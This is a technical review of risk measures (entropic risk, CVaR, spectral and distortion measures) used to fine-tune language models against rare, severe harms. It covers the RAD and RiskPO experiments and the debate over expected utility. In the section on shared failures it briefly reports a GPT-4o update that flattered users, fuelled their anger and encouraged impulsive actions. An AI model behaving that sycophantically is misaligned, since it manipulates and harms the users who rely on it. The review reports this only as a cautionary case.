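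Udovichenko and colleagues compared it with the squared-exponential loss and with a "softplus" loss based on a rule in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When trading returns followed a normal distribution, all three performed about equally well. When the payoff included a squared price change, the softplus loss learned the wrong value, because it is exact only for normal distributions. In that task, the entropic value exists only if risk aversion times the variance of each price move is less than 1, which is a practical example of the heavy-tail problem.

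In an option-hedging task with risk aversion set to 10, all five runs with the squared-exponential loss failed, while the Itakura–Saito and softplus losses converged. At high risk aversion, Itakura–Saito gave more consistent results than softplus. The two did about equally well in a simulated warehouse on a 5 × 5 grid, where the test changed how often items appeared in each cell, and both outperformed the squared-exponential loss.

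Granados and Pacheco keep the squared-exponential loss but make it more stable. In their method, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic (rsEAC), the critic predicts the logarithm of the exponential value. The algorithm factors the largest exponential out of each gradient, rescales it across the batch, and clips what remains. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, this critic led to optimal policies at all four settings of risk sensitivity, whereas a critic that predicted the exponential directly did so at only one.

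Granados and Pacheco then tested rsEAC on three simulated robots (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant). The robots could move in either direction, but on one side the reward included random noise that averaged zero. Over 10 training runs per task, rsEAC learned to stay mostly out of the noisy region and earned average rewards comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It beat R-AC, an earlier entropic method, on all three tasks. Granados and Pacheco caution that their fixes may not stabilize training in every setting and that the risk parameter still needs tuning for each task.

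The results are good evidence that both techniques work as numerical fixes. They are weaker evidence that the techniques help prevent severe harm, because experiments with symmetric noise test aversion to variability rather than aversion to a disaster that almost never occurs in training.

### Risk-seeking training for reasoning

Researchers have used the entropic objective on language models mainly to improve mathematical reasoning, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary training often raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, but does little for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Giving extra weight to high rewards encourages the model to explore unusual solutions that sometimes work.

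Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximize

E over prompts of { (1/b) log E[exp(b · r) | prompt] }

with b above zero, which is risk-seeking. They note that a negative b would be risk-averse but don't train with one. Their method, RS-GRPO, changes only the response weights in GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, they started the policy near an action worth 0.6. Ordinary training stayed there, while training with b of at least 4 found the best action, worth 1.0.

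Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, with RS-GRPO instead of GRPO raised average pass@32 over six benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3% and pass@1 from 26.6% to 28.6%. Setting b to 2 gave the best balance. But the model also became less consistent, going from always being right to being right only most of the time on 3% of problems and moving the other way on only 1%. That can be a good trade when a checker will pick out the correct answer, but it is a bad one when every failure reaches a user.

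*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the entropic objective becomes the average reward as b approaches 0, and that its gradient points in the same direction as MaxRL's as b grows. MaxRL maximizes the average logarithm of each prompt's pass rate. Both MaxRL and a large b concentrate training on prompts that the model rarely solves.

CurveRL instead ranks each prompt's pass rate against pass rates from recent training steps and maximizes the average logarithm of the rank. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CurveRL reached an average pass@64 of 39.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 37.7% for MaxRL and 32.6% for GRPO. Its pass@1 was also slightly higher than both. Sun and colleagues conclude that no single objective is best for every purpose, because the choice depends on the designer's attitude to risk.

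### Whether anyone has trained against harm this way

No published study appears to fine-tune a language model against harm scores with the plain entropic objective. Chaudhary and colleagues used CVaR and mention EVaR only as future work. Liu and colleagues also used CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues use entropic optimal transport, where "entropic" refers to a way of smoothing the comparison between two cost distributions. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies entropic risk token by token. The closest work may be *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, but there entropic risk is part of a contest between policies.

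Reversing the sign of b in RS-GRPO would not be enough to fill this gap. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and a prompt produces harm with probability h. Its entropic risk is

(1/θ) log(1 + h · (exp(θ) − 1))

A prompt's entropic risk rises steeply when its failure probability h is small and levels off as h grows. With θ = 4, the same small reduction in h lowers this risk about 26 times as much for a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts as for one that fails half the time. Averaging the risk over prompts would therefore focus training on prompts that are already fairly safe and neglect the ones that fail most often.

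Pooling all the responses before taking the logarithm avoids this imbalance. But with pass-or-fail scores, the pooled entropic risk depends only on the overall failure rate, so it ranks policies exactly as the mean does. A useful test would need scores that distinguish severe harms from mild ones, and enough examples of severe harms to check that the highest scores are right.

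## Spectral and distortion risk measures as training objectives

CVaR at alpha = 1% assigns policies A and B the same value, and entropic risk can rank policies differently when the unit of cost changes. Spectral and distortion risk measures can give rarer outcomes more weight without depending on the unit, but the developer has to choose a whole function instead of a single number. One research group has compared several such functions for making a language model safer, but it mostly tested them on fairly common harms.

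### Weighting the quantiles

A spectral risk measure sorts the costs from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average:

ρ(Z) = ∫ w(u) · q(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here q(u) is the quantile of the cost Z at level u, and w(u) is its weight. The function w, called the spectrum, must be nonnegative, average 1, and never decrease as u rises. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. A weight of 1/alpha above level 1 − alpha, and 0 below it, gives CVaR.

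The measure is easy to estimate from a batch of responses. If four responses have costs of 0, 0, 2 and 10 and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the estimated risk is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6.

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when its weights meet the three conditions. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse quantiles.

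### Distorting the probabilities

A distortion risk measure is an expected cost under altered probabilities, as *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes it. When costs are never negative, the ordinary mean equals the integral of P(Z > z) over all z from 0 upwards. A distortion measure passes each of these tail probabilities through a function g first:

ρ(Z) = ∫ g(P(Z > z)) dz, for z from 0 to infinity

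The distortion function g is nondecreasing, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(p) > p for small p, the risk measure gives rare harms more weight than the mean does.

Suppose a policy has a cost L with probability p and 0 otherwise. The chance of exceeding z is p for every z below L and 0 above it, so the distortion measure is L · g(p). In the spectral formula, the harm fills the top fraction p of quantile levels, so the risk is L times the total weight above level 1 − p. The two results agree for every p if

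w(u) = g′(1 − u)

where g′ is the slope of g. Any other distribution of costs is a stack of thin layers of this kind, so the match holds in general. The weights never fall as costs rise if the slope of g never rises with p, which means that g is concave. Concave distortions and spectral measures are therefore the same family, apart from distortions that jump at p = 0 and so put some weight on the worst possible cost.

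### Mixing CVaRs

Another way to build a spectrum is to average CVaRs at different alphas. An equal mixture of CVaR at 1% and CVaR at 0.01% puts a weight of 50 on outcomes between the 99% and 99.99% levels and 5,050 on those above. It gives policy A a risk of 10 and policy B a risk of 505, so it penalizes the rare disaster much more heavily while still penalizing moderate harm.

Every spectrum is a mixture of this kind, because each rise in the weights amounts to adding some CVaR.

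Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, also proved that CVaR is the smallest law-invariant coherent risk measure that is never below VaR at the same alpha. A developer who wants to replace a VaR limit with the least cautious measure of this kind should therefore use CVaR.

The mean is CVaR at alpha = 100%, so mixtures of CVaRs also include trade-offs between the average and the tail. *Portfolio optimization with spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi and Simonetti, 2002) uses this to show that balancing an investment's expected return against its risk is equivalent to minimizing one suitable spectral measure. The same simplification works for a language model with a single score, but not when separate models score helpfulness and harm, because the best response by one score may be the worst by the other.

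### Five common weightings

In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A larger λ or a smaller r means more risk aversion.

| | Distortion g(p) | Weight w(u) | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | min(p/alpha, 1) | 1/alpha above 1 − alpha, otherwise 0 | 1/alpha |
| Power | 1 − (1 − p)^(λ + 1) | (λ + 1) · u^λ | λ + 1 |
| Exponential | (1 − exp(−λp)) / (1 − exp(−λ)) | λ · exp(λu) / (exp(λ) − 1) | λ / (1 − exp(−λ)) |
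| Proportional hazard, 0 < r < 1 | p^r | r · (1 − u)^(r − 1) | No limit |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ) | exp(λ · Φ⁻¹(u) − λ²/2) | No limit |

When λ + 1 is a whole number n, the power weighting gives the average cost of the worst of n independent responses. This is because, if each response has probability p of a cost above z, the probability that at least one of the n does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) lists this measure as MinVaR. The Wang distortion converts a probability to a position on the normal bell curve, shifts it by λ standard deviations and converts it back. With λ = 1, a 1% probability becomes about 9.2%.

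Policies A and B each have a single harmful cost, so each policy's risk is that cost times g(p). The square-root distortion is the proportional hazard distortion with r = 0.5. It raises policy A's probability of harm from 1% to 10%, for a risk of 10 · 0.1 = 1, and policy B's from 0.01% to 1%, for a risk of 1000 · 0.01 = 10.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 in 1% of responses | 1000 in 0.01% | 0.1 in all |
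| CVaR, alpha = 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Power, λ = 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Exponential, λ = 3 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Wang, λ = 1 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Square root | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The power and exponential weightings hardly separate policies A and B. When costs are nonnegative, a spectral measure can't exceed the mean times the largest weight, which is 3 for this power weighting and about 3.2 for the exponential. Both weightings are also nearly flat over the worst 1% of responses. A weighting can distinguish a one-in-10,000 disaster from a one-in-100 nuisance only if it keeps rising steeply far into the tail, as the square-root and Wang weightings do.

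### Why prospect theory's weights are not coherent

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. People tend to treat a 1% chance as larger than it is and a 99% chance as smaller. The distortion function therefore has an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between.

The steepness near 1 gives extra weight to the least harmful responses. The weights first fall and then rise as responses become more harmful, so by Acerbi's theorem the measure isn't coherent. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) also classifies the prospect-theory measure as non-coherent.

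For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated

g(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Suppose that 90% of a model's responses contain a factual error, 90% contain a rude remark, and every response contains at least one of the two. If each fault carries a loss of 10, the risk of each on its own is about 7.7. But 80% of responses contain both faults and the rest contain one, so the risk of the total loss is about 16.7. This is more than the sum of the two separate risks, which violates subadditivity.

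The function treats rare harms cautiously, giving policy A a risk of about 0.4 and policy B a risk of 1.7. The practical problem is at the other end, where training could reduce the measured risk by slightly improving responses that were already the best. A developer who likes how prospect theory treats rare events could keep the steep part near 0 and replace the rest with a concave curve.

### Training against a distortion measure

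To train against a distortion measure, a developer can differentiate its formula. The gradient of P(Z > z) is the average of ∇log π(Y | X) over responses that cost more than z, counting the others as 0. This gives

∇ρ = E[h(c) · ∇log π(Y | X)], where h(c) = ∫ g′(P(Z > z)) dz, for z from 0 to c

The penalty h(c) therefore rises with cost, and it rises faster where costs that high are rare. The square-root distortion penalizes policy A's harmful response 5 times as heavily as the gradient of the mean does, and policy B's 50 times as heavily. With the Wang distortion at λ = 1, the factors are about 6 and 25. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* develops algorithms based on this type of gradient for general reinforcement learning.

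### RAD's dominance constraint

Chittepu and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a single risk measure. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from first-order stochastic dominance. If every quantile of one policy's costs is at or below the same quantile of another's, the first policy is at least as safe under every spectral measure.

Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. Policy A has a higher quantile than policy B at the 99.5% level but a lower one at the 99.995% level. RAD therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with the total amount by which the new policy's quantiles, q(u), lie below those of the reference policy, q₀(u):

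G = ∫ w(u) · max(q₀(u) − q(u), 0) du

Training maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, subject to G ≥ κ, where κ is the required improvement. The weights w(u) can come from any spectrum.

To see what this guarantees, let R be the reverse gap, the weighted amount by which the new policy's quantiles lie above the reference policy's. Chittepu and colleagues show that

ρ(reference costs) − ρ(new costs) = G − R

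If R is zero, the spectral risk falls by at least κ. Otherwise, the constraint doesn't guarantee any reduction, because it rewards improvements without limiting how much other quantiles can worsen.

Suppose κ is 10 and the weights are those of CVaR at alpha = 10%. A new policy lowers costs by 12 between the 90% and 99% levels but raises them by 1000 in the worst 1%. G is 0.9 · 12 = 10.8 and R is 100, so the new policy meets the constraint even though its CVaR is about 89 higher than the reference policy's.

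Chittepu and colleagues say that the reverse gap typically approaches zero as training converges, but they report only the difference between G and R. Capping R would enforce dominance more directly, but the guarantee would still be relative to a reference policy that may itself be dangerous.

### The optimal transport gradient

RAD computes the gradient of G in five steps:

1. Sample responses from both policies, score them, and represent each policy's costs by a fixed number of quantiles.
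2. Treat G as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability from a cost x under the new policy to a cost y under the reference policy carries a charge of max(y − x, 0). The cheapest total charge equals the unweighted G.
3. Add a small entropy term, which spreads the transport plan slightly and makes its total charge differentiable. A standard procedure, Sinkhorn iteration, finds the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.
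4. Calculate how much the total charge changes when each of the new policy's quantiles moves, and multiply by the weight w(u) for that quantile.
5. Give each response a bonus for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, in proportion to the result of step 4.

The last step approximates the gradient of each quantile. The exact gradient is divided by the probability density of costs at that quantile, but Chittepu and colleagues leave out the density because it is unknown. For a single quantile, this changes only the size of the update. When the method adds up many quantiles, the omission also changes their relative importance and underweights severe harms in the tail, where costs are spread out and the density is low.

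With the density included, a response's bonus falls in proportion to the increase in its cost, as in the exact gradient of a spectral measure. Without the density, the bonus depends essentially on the response's rank, so RAD's training updates mostly don't measure severity, although its constraint does. If the second-worst response in a batch has a cost of 10, the worst gets about the same signal whether its cost is 11 or 1000.

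### How RAD's weightings performed

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with two responses per prompt and three random seeds per weighting. Their prompts and preference data came from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching cap on expected cost. The reference policy was the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses.

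Their CVaR weighting used α = 10%, the power weighting used λ = 2, and the exponential weighting used λ = 3. The linear weighting is the power weighting with λ = 1. They also included VaR, smoothed over nearby quantiles, although it isn't a spectral measure.

The table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classified as safe. It also compares each policy with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o-mini selected the less harmful one or marked a tie. Figures in parentheses are standard deviations over the three seeds.

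| Policy | Judged safe | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.55 (0.00) | 11.5% (2.5) | 68.1% (2.6) |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 (0.00) | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 0.92 (0.05) | 38.0% (6.9) | 39.8% (8.4) |
| RAD, VaR | 0.88 (0.10) | 39.6% (10.6) | 31.8% (9.7) |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 (0.00) | 28.6% (7.8) | 24.9% (6.6) |
| RAD, linear | 0.94 (0.03) | 34.2% (2.8) | 28.9% (13.4) |
| RAD, power | 0.96 (0.01) | 30.4% (2.0) | 20.7% (2.7) |
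| RAD, exponential | 0.96 (0.01) | 28.0% (6.1) | 19.9% (2.2) |
| RAD, "Wang" | 0.96 (0.00) | 24.7% (1.7) | 25.5% (8.1) |

The uniform weighting did no better than Safe RLHF, so comparing whole distributions doesn't seem to help much by itself. Extra weight on high costs helped on the BeaverTails prompts, where CVaR cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3%. Compared with Safe RLHF, CVaR also reduced the tail cost it was trained on but raised the average cost, as a tail objective might.

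But Chittepu and colleagues measured safety with the same cost model they used in training, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. It is also unclear how they set the line between safe and unsafe. They report following Safe RLHF's procedure, which uses safety labels to set the zero point, but they also report training the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which leaves the zero point arbitrary.

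HarmBench is a better test because the judge played no part in training. The power and exponential weightings won noticeably more often than they lost. For the other weightings, the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. With only three seeds, even the better results are uncertain. A win also doesn't show how harmful the losing response was.

Some of the safety gains came with a loss of helpfulness. By the reward model's scores, the policies trained with VaR, CVaR and linear weights were less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the others were about equally helpful. The power and exponential weightings therefore best balanced safety and helpfulness in this experiment. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because κ = 10 requires an average improvement of 10 over the worst tenth of responses for CVaR and over all responses for the uniform weighting.

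### The mislabeled Wang weighting

The policy labeled "Wang" probably didn't use Wang weights. Chittepu and colleagues print the weight as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ) / (1 − Φ(λ))

The printed weight resembles the distortion function, but the correct weight is that function's slope, exp(λ · Φ⁻¹(u) − λ²/2). At the paper's setting of λ = 0.7, the printed weights average about 2.85 instead of 1. After rescaling, the largest is only 1.45, so the weighting is close to uniform, whereas true Wang weights rise without limit.

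Their results suggest that they used the printed formula. The weighted improvement over the SFT policy was 433 for "Wang", about three times the unweighted improvement of 145, while the two figures were nearly equal for the linear, power and exponential weightings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the real Wang distortion works.

### How far into the tail the weightings reach

van Beesten (2024), in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, provides a way to compare spectra by matching each one to a CVaR. The match depends on the kind of tail the costs have. For costs that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the worst of three independent responses costs 1.83 on average. CVaR at alpha = 43% is also 1.83, so 43% is the equivalent alpha for the power weighting with λ = 2.

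By the same calculation, RAD's exponential weighting corresponds to an alpha of about 46% and its linear weighting to about 61%, so both are only mildly risk-averse. Even the CVaR weighting covered the worst tenth of responses, so the experiments, like earlier CVaR experiments on language models, tested how to reduce common harms.

### RiskPO and mathematical reasoning

In *RiskPO*, researchers at Peking University used quantile weights to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Each answer is either right or wrong, so they grouped questions into bundles and ranked the bundles by the number of correct answers. The worst fifth of bundles gets a weight of 1 + ω, the middle three fifths a weight of 1, and the best fifth a weight of 0. Because ω is at least 0, these weights form a spectrum after rescaling if wrong answers count as losses.

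RiskPO averaged 46.7% accuracy on six difficult benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO, which optimizes average reward, and 43.9% for DAPO, the strongest alternative tested. Its largest gain over DAPO was on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, but that gain was two of only 30 questions. On two easier benchmarks, bundling questions in groups of five raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 68.3%.

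This result seems to conflict with the work of Jiang and colleagues, who improved reasoning with risk-seeking training. The results differ partly because the methods rank different things. Jiang and colleagues gave extra weight to the best answers to each question, which favors questions the model rarely solves. RiskPO gives extra weight to the worst bundles, which also tend to contain difficult questions. Both methods shift training towards hard problems, and neither study tested whether a spectrum can prevent severe harm.

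### Choosing a spectrum

The axioms don't determine which spectrum to use. Acerbi found no natural choice on purely financial grounds and treated the weights as expressing an investor's attitude to risk. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* similarly notes that no measure is universally accepted as ideal.

A spectrum derived from a utility function can give a lower risk as the parameter meant to represent risk aversion rises. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, derived spectra from two standard utility functions. With the exponential function and normally distributed losses, risk rose from 0.28 to 1.08 to 1.95 as the risk-aversion parameter rose from 1 to 5 to 25. The other function gave the proportional-hazard weights, with r as the risk-aversion parameter. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the risk from 0.70 to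 0.10, because a larger r puts less weight on the tail. The measure is still coherent, so the mistake is in reading r as risk aversion.

Dowd and Cotter's calculations also show that a numerical estimate can easily be far too low when the spectrum is steep. At r = 0.1, they obtained a risk of 1.93, but the exact value is more than 3. The estimate was low because their grid had only about ten million points, and a fifth of the total weight falls on the worst ten-millionth of outcomes. Their finding that risk falls again when r is very small has the same cause. Fine-tuning on a few hundred responses at a time would miss far more of the tail.

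van Beesten suggests choosing a spectrum by deciding how cautiously to treat losses with different kinds of tail, then fitting the weights to those decisions. This could suit an investor with long records of past losses. A developer usually knows little about the shape of the tail of harmful responses, and may find it easier to say how often each level of harm would be tolerable.

Those tolerances determine g. If a cost L is the only harm, a cap d on the risk allows it with any probability p for which L · g(p) ≤ d. With a cap of 1, the most frequent harm allowed is:

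| Severity of harm | CVaR, alpha = 10% | Wang, λ = 1 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The three caps are about equally strict for a harm of 10 but differ greatly for a harm of 1000. A harm ten times as severe must be ten times as rare under CVaR and a hundred times as rare under the square root. A developer who wants such a harm to be a thousand times as rare could use the proportional hazard with r = 1/3.

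This seems the most practical way to choose a spectrum for rare severe harms, because it starts from a judgment that developers and regulators can discuss. It requires a cost model that scores severity accurately. If the cost model gave a harm of severity 1000 a score of 20, the square-root cap would allow that harm once in 400 responses instead of once in a million.

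## Whether expected cost on a better severity scale would be enough

Under the square-root distortion, a harm ten times as severe has to be a hundred times as rare to meet the same limit. For a single kind of harm, a developer could get the same result by squaring the severity scores and capping their mean, because L · √p ≤ d is the same condition as L² · p ≤ d². This suggests a general objection to risk measures, which is that if severe harms deserve more weight, the developer can put that weight into the cost scale and keep fine-tuning against expected cost.

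### The argument for expected cost

The objection rests on three premises:

1. A developer answers for the total harm from all of a model's responses.
2. Total harm is the sum of the separate harms.
3. The cost scale reflects true severity, so one harm of 1000 is as bad as a hundred harms of 10.

If all three are true, the least harmful policy is the one with the lowest expected cost. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models handle billions of requests a day, so a billion responses is a realistic number. Over that many responses, policy A would cause 10 million harms of 10 units each, policy B 100,000 harms of 1000 units, and policy C a billion harms of 0.1 units. Each total is 100 million units, so on these premises there is no reason to prefer one policy to another.

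### The independence axiom

A more formal argument comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses it to examine which goals can be written as maximizing expected reward. The theorem covers preferences between gambles that meet four conditions: any two gambles are comparable, the preferences are transitive and continuous, and they satisfy independence. Independence means that if P is at least as good as Q, then for any third gamble R and any λ between 0 and 1,

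λP + (1 − λ)R is at least as good as λQ + (1 − λ)R

Here λP + (1 − λ)R means facing P with probability λ and R otherwise. Anyone who meets the four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some function u of the outcome, called a utility function.

The theorem doesn't determine which function of cost to average, so a developer who meets all four conditions could minimize the average cost, the average squared cost or the average of exp(θ · cost). The step from expected utility to expected cost depends entirely on the premise that the cost scale reflects true severity.

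*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives. This is too broad for scores of whole responses, because entropic risk is risk-sensitive and satisfies independence. It ranks policies by their expected exponential cost, which is an expected utility on a rescaled cost. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) proves a partial converse for a family of measures that share the threshold form of CVaR and entropic risk. A measure in this family must be entropic risk or the mean if mixing any two losses with the same third loss by a fair coin never changes their order.

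CVaR violates independence. Suppose a company is choosing between policy G, which has a cost of 20 in 2% of responses, and policy H, which has a cost of 30 in 1%. All their other responses are harmless. The company is also considering sending a random half of all requests to an older model that never causes harm.

| | Policy G | Policy H | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at alpha = 1%, all requests | 20 | 30 | G |
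| CVaR at alpha = 1%, half of requests | 20 | 15 | H |
| Mean, all requests | 0.4 | 0.3 | H |
| Mean, half of requests | 0.2 | 0.15 | H |

The choice between G and H affects only the requests that the older model doesn't answer, yet which policy is safer by CVaR depends on whether the older model is in use.

The square-root distortion passes this test but fails when the shared half is harmful. A policy that always has a cost of 1 has a risk of 1, and a policy with a cost of 4 in 7% of responses has a risk of 1.06. If each policy instead handles half the traffic, and a policy that always has a cost of 4 handles the other half, the risks become 3.12 and 2.93, which reverses their order. Among distortion measures, only the mean satisfies independence in every case.

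*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that an objective can't be equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility. CVaR is a non-expected utility, so no fixed severity scale can reproduce its ranking of all policies. With a fixed threshold η, CVaR's formula is the mean of a rescaled cost, but the threshold changes with the policy. For policy G, the threshold falls from 20 to 0 when the older model takes half the requests, which causes the reversal in the table.

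Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, give an economic interpretation in which someone who maximizes expected return under a CVaR limit behaves as if they were unsure which of several utility functions to use and judged each option by the least favorable one.

### Whether violating independence is a mistake

Many people violate independence in an example that Maurice Allais published in 1953. They prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome. The two choices differ only in that outcome, which is $1 million in the first and nothing in the second.

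A review of Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to preferences that don't fit expected utility theory: reject the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit. Buchak, a philosopher, rejects the theory. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she argues that people can differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities, even if they agree on how good and how likely each outcome is. In her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes.

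Buchak's theory applies a distortion measure to utilities, which permits extra weight on bad outcomes. Buchak's usual example squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If utility is the negative of cost, this is the power distortion with λ = 1, the average cost of the worse of two responses. It gives policies A and B almost identical risks, 0.199 and 0.200, so a developer who regards policy B as much worse needs a far steeper weighting.

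Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, answers that expected utility can accommodate all the same preferences if we redescribe each outcome to include the gamble it came from. Buchak replies that the resulting utilities make little sense. In one example, outcomes originally worth 3, 5 and 6 get utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest utility. The equivalent in fine-tuning would be to score the same text differently depending on which policy wrote it. An annotator couldn't sensibly do that, although CVaR's moving threshold has a similar effect.

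Pettigrew also argues that risk-weighted values are less accurate estimates of how gambles will turn out. Buchak accepts this as a drawback of the theory but holds that decision theory is for ranking options. A developer can easily separate estimating from ranking, because the mean is the right forecast of total harm whichever objective the model was trained on.

### Risk aversion over many responses

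The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but would have accepted a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates that one bet is worth −$25 and a hundred are worth about $4,005, using Buchak's squared probabilities and treating utility as equal to money. As the number of independent bets grows, the value per bet approaches the ordinary average of $50. Thoma concludes that someone who plans for a lifetime of choices should act almost as expected utility theory recommends, so the two theories differ little in practice.

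In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends the long-run argument to moral choices. Zhao argues that for a long enough series of choices, almost everyone should prefer a policy of always picking the option with the higher expected value, however cautious they are about a single choice.

The argument is strong for language models because they produce so many responses. If policy B's failures are independent, the standard deviation of its total harm over a billion responses is about 316,000, or 0.3% of the expected 100 million. The CVaR of the total at alpha = 1% is about 100.8 million, whereas multiplying the CVaR of a single response by a billion would give 10 billion. If the premises hold, a developer who is averse to a high total therefore has almost no reason to train against the CVaR of individual responses.

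Entropic risk behaves differently because the entropic risk of a total of independent costs is the sum of their individual entropic risks. At θ = 0.01, policy B's total has an entropic risk of about 116 billion. A developer who applied this measure to total harm would accept a guaranteed harm of 115 billion to avoid a total that is almost sure to be close to 100 million. Zhao excludes exponential utility functions for this reason. One of Zhao's examples is a person who would rather lose $50 for certain than face a one-in-10³⁰ chance of losing $100. When responses are independent, entropic risk is easier to defend as a severity scale for single responses than as an attitude to total harm.

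### Failures shared by many users

Zhao's argument requires the outcomes to be independent. If one coin toss decided all hundred bets, the colleague would either win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and someone who refused the single bet would have no reason to accept the hundred.

Users of the same model are exposed to the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalizing the concern that institutions using one model will make the same errors. On April 25, 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about mental health. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people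 used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that gives 1% of responses a cost of 1000, and is otherwise harmless. Before release, any single response has a 0.01% chance of a cost of 1000, just as under policy B. The expected total cost over a billion responses is also 100 million. But the actual total will be either 0 or about 10 billion, so its CVaR at alpha = 1% is about 10 billion, a hundred times as high as when failures are independent.

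This weakens the case for expected cost, but training against the CVaR of individual responses doesn't solve the problem. That measure depends only on the distribution of a single response's cost, which is the same whether failures are shared or independent. To reduce the risk of a shared flaw, a developer would have to compare total harm across different possible flaws, attacks or patterns of use.

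CVaR does help with one kind of shared failure, because it allows for the worst cases becoming more common, as they would if a jailbreak spread. At alpha = 1%, it allows for a hundredfold increase, which would raise the total harm from policy A or B to 10 billion. Even a risk-neutral developer can use CVaR to protect against uncertainty about how common the worst cases will be.

### Harms that do not add up

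Some harms compound. For example, suppose a bet raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% with each toss, but only because a few people become extremely rich. Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that a typical person loses about 5% per toss, and that everyone loses in the long run. An AI agent that manages someone's savings or files could cause this kind of damage, since each loss reduces what is left to recover with. Such harm should be measured by the final damage, because adding up separate losses gives the wrong total.

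Shared failures can also affect the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on how often systems with shared components exclude the same individuals. Ten rejections may do more harm if they all go to one job applicant than if they are spread across ten.

When harms are irreversible, the total can instead be less than the sum of the harms counted separately. If a model reveals how to make a new weapon, the first disclosure may do most of the damage. Reducing the rate of disclosure from one in 10,000 responses to one in a million would still leave about 1,000 disclosures in a billion responses. Keeping the chance of even one disclosure in those responses below 1% would require a rate of about one in 100 billion. Neither the mean nor CVaR of individual responses represents this well, because most of the harm depends on whether a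 disclosure ever happens.

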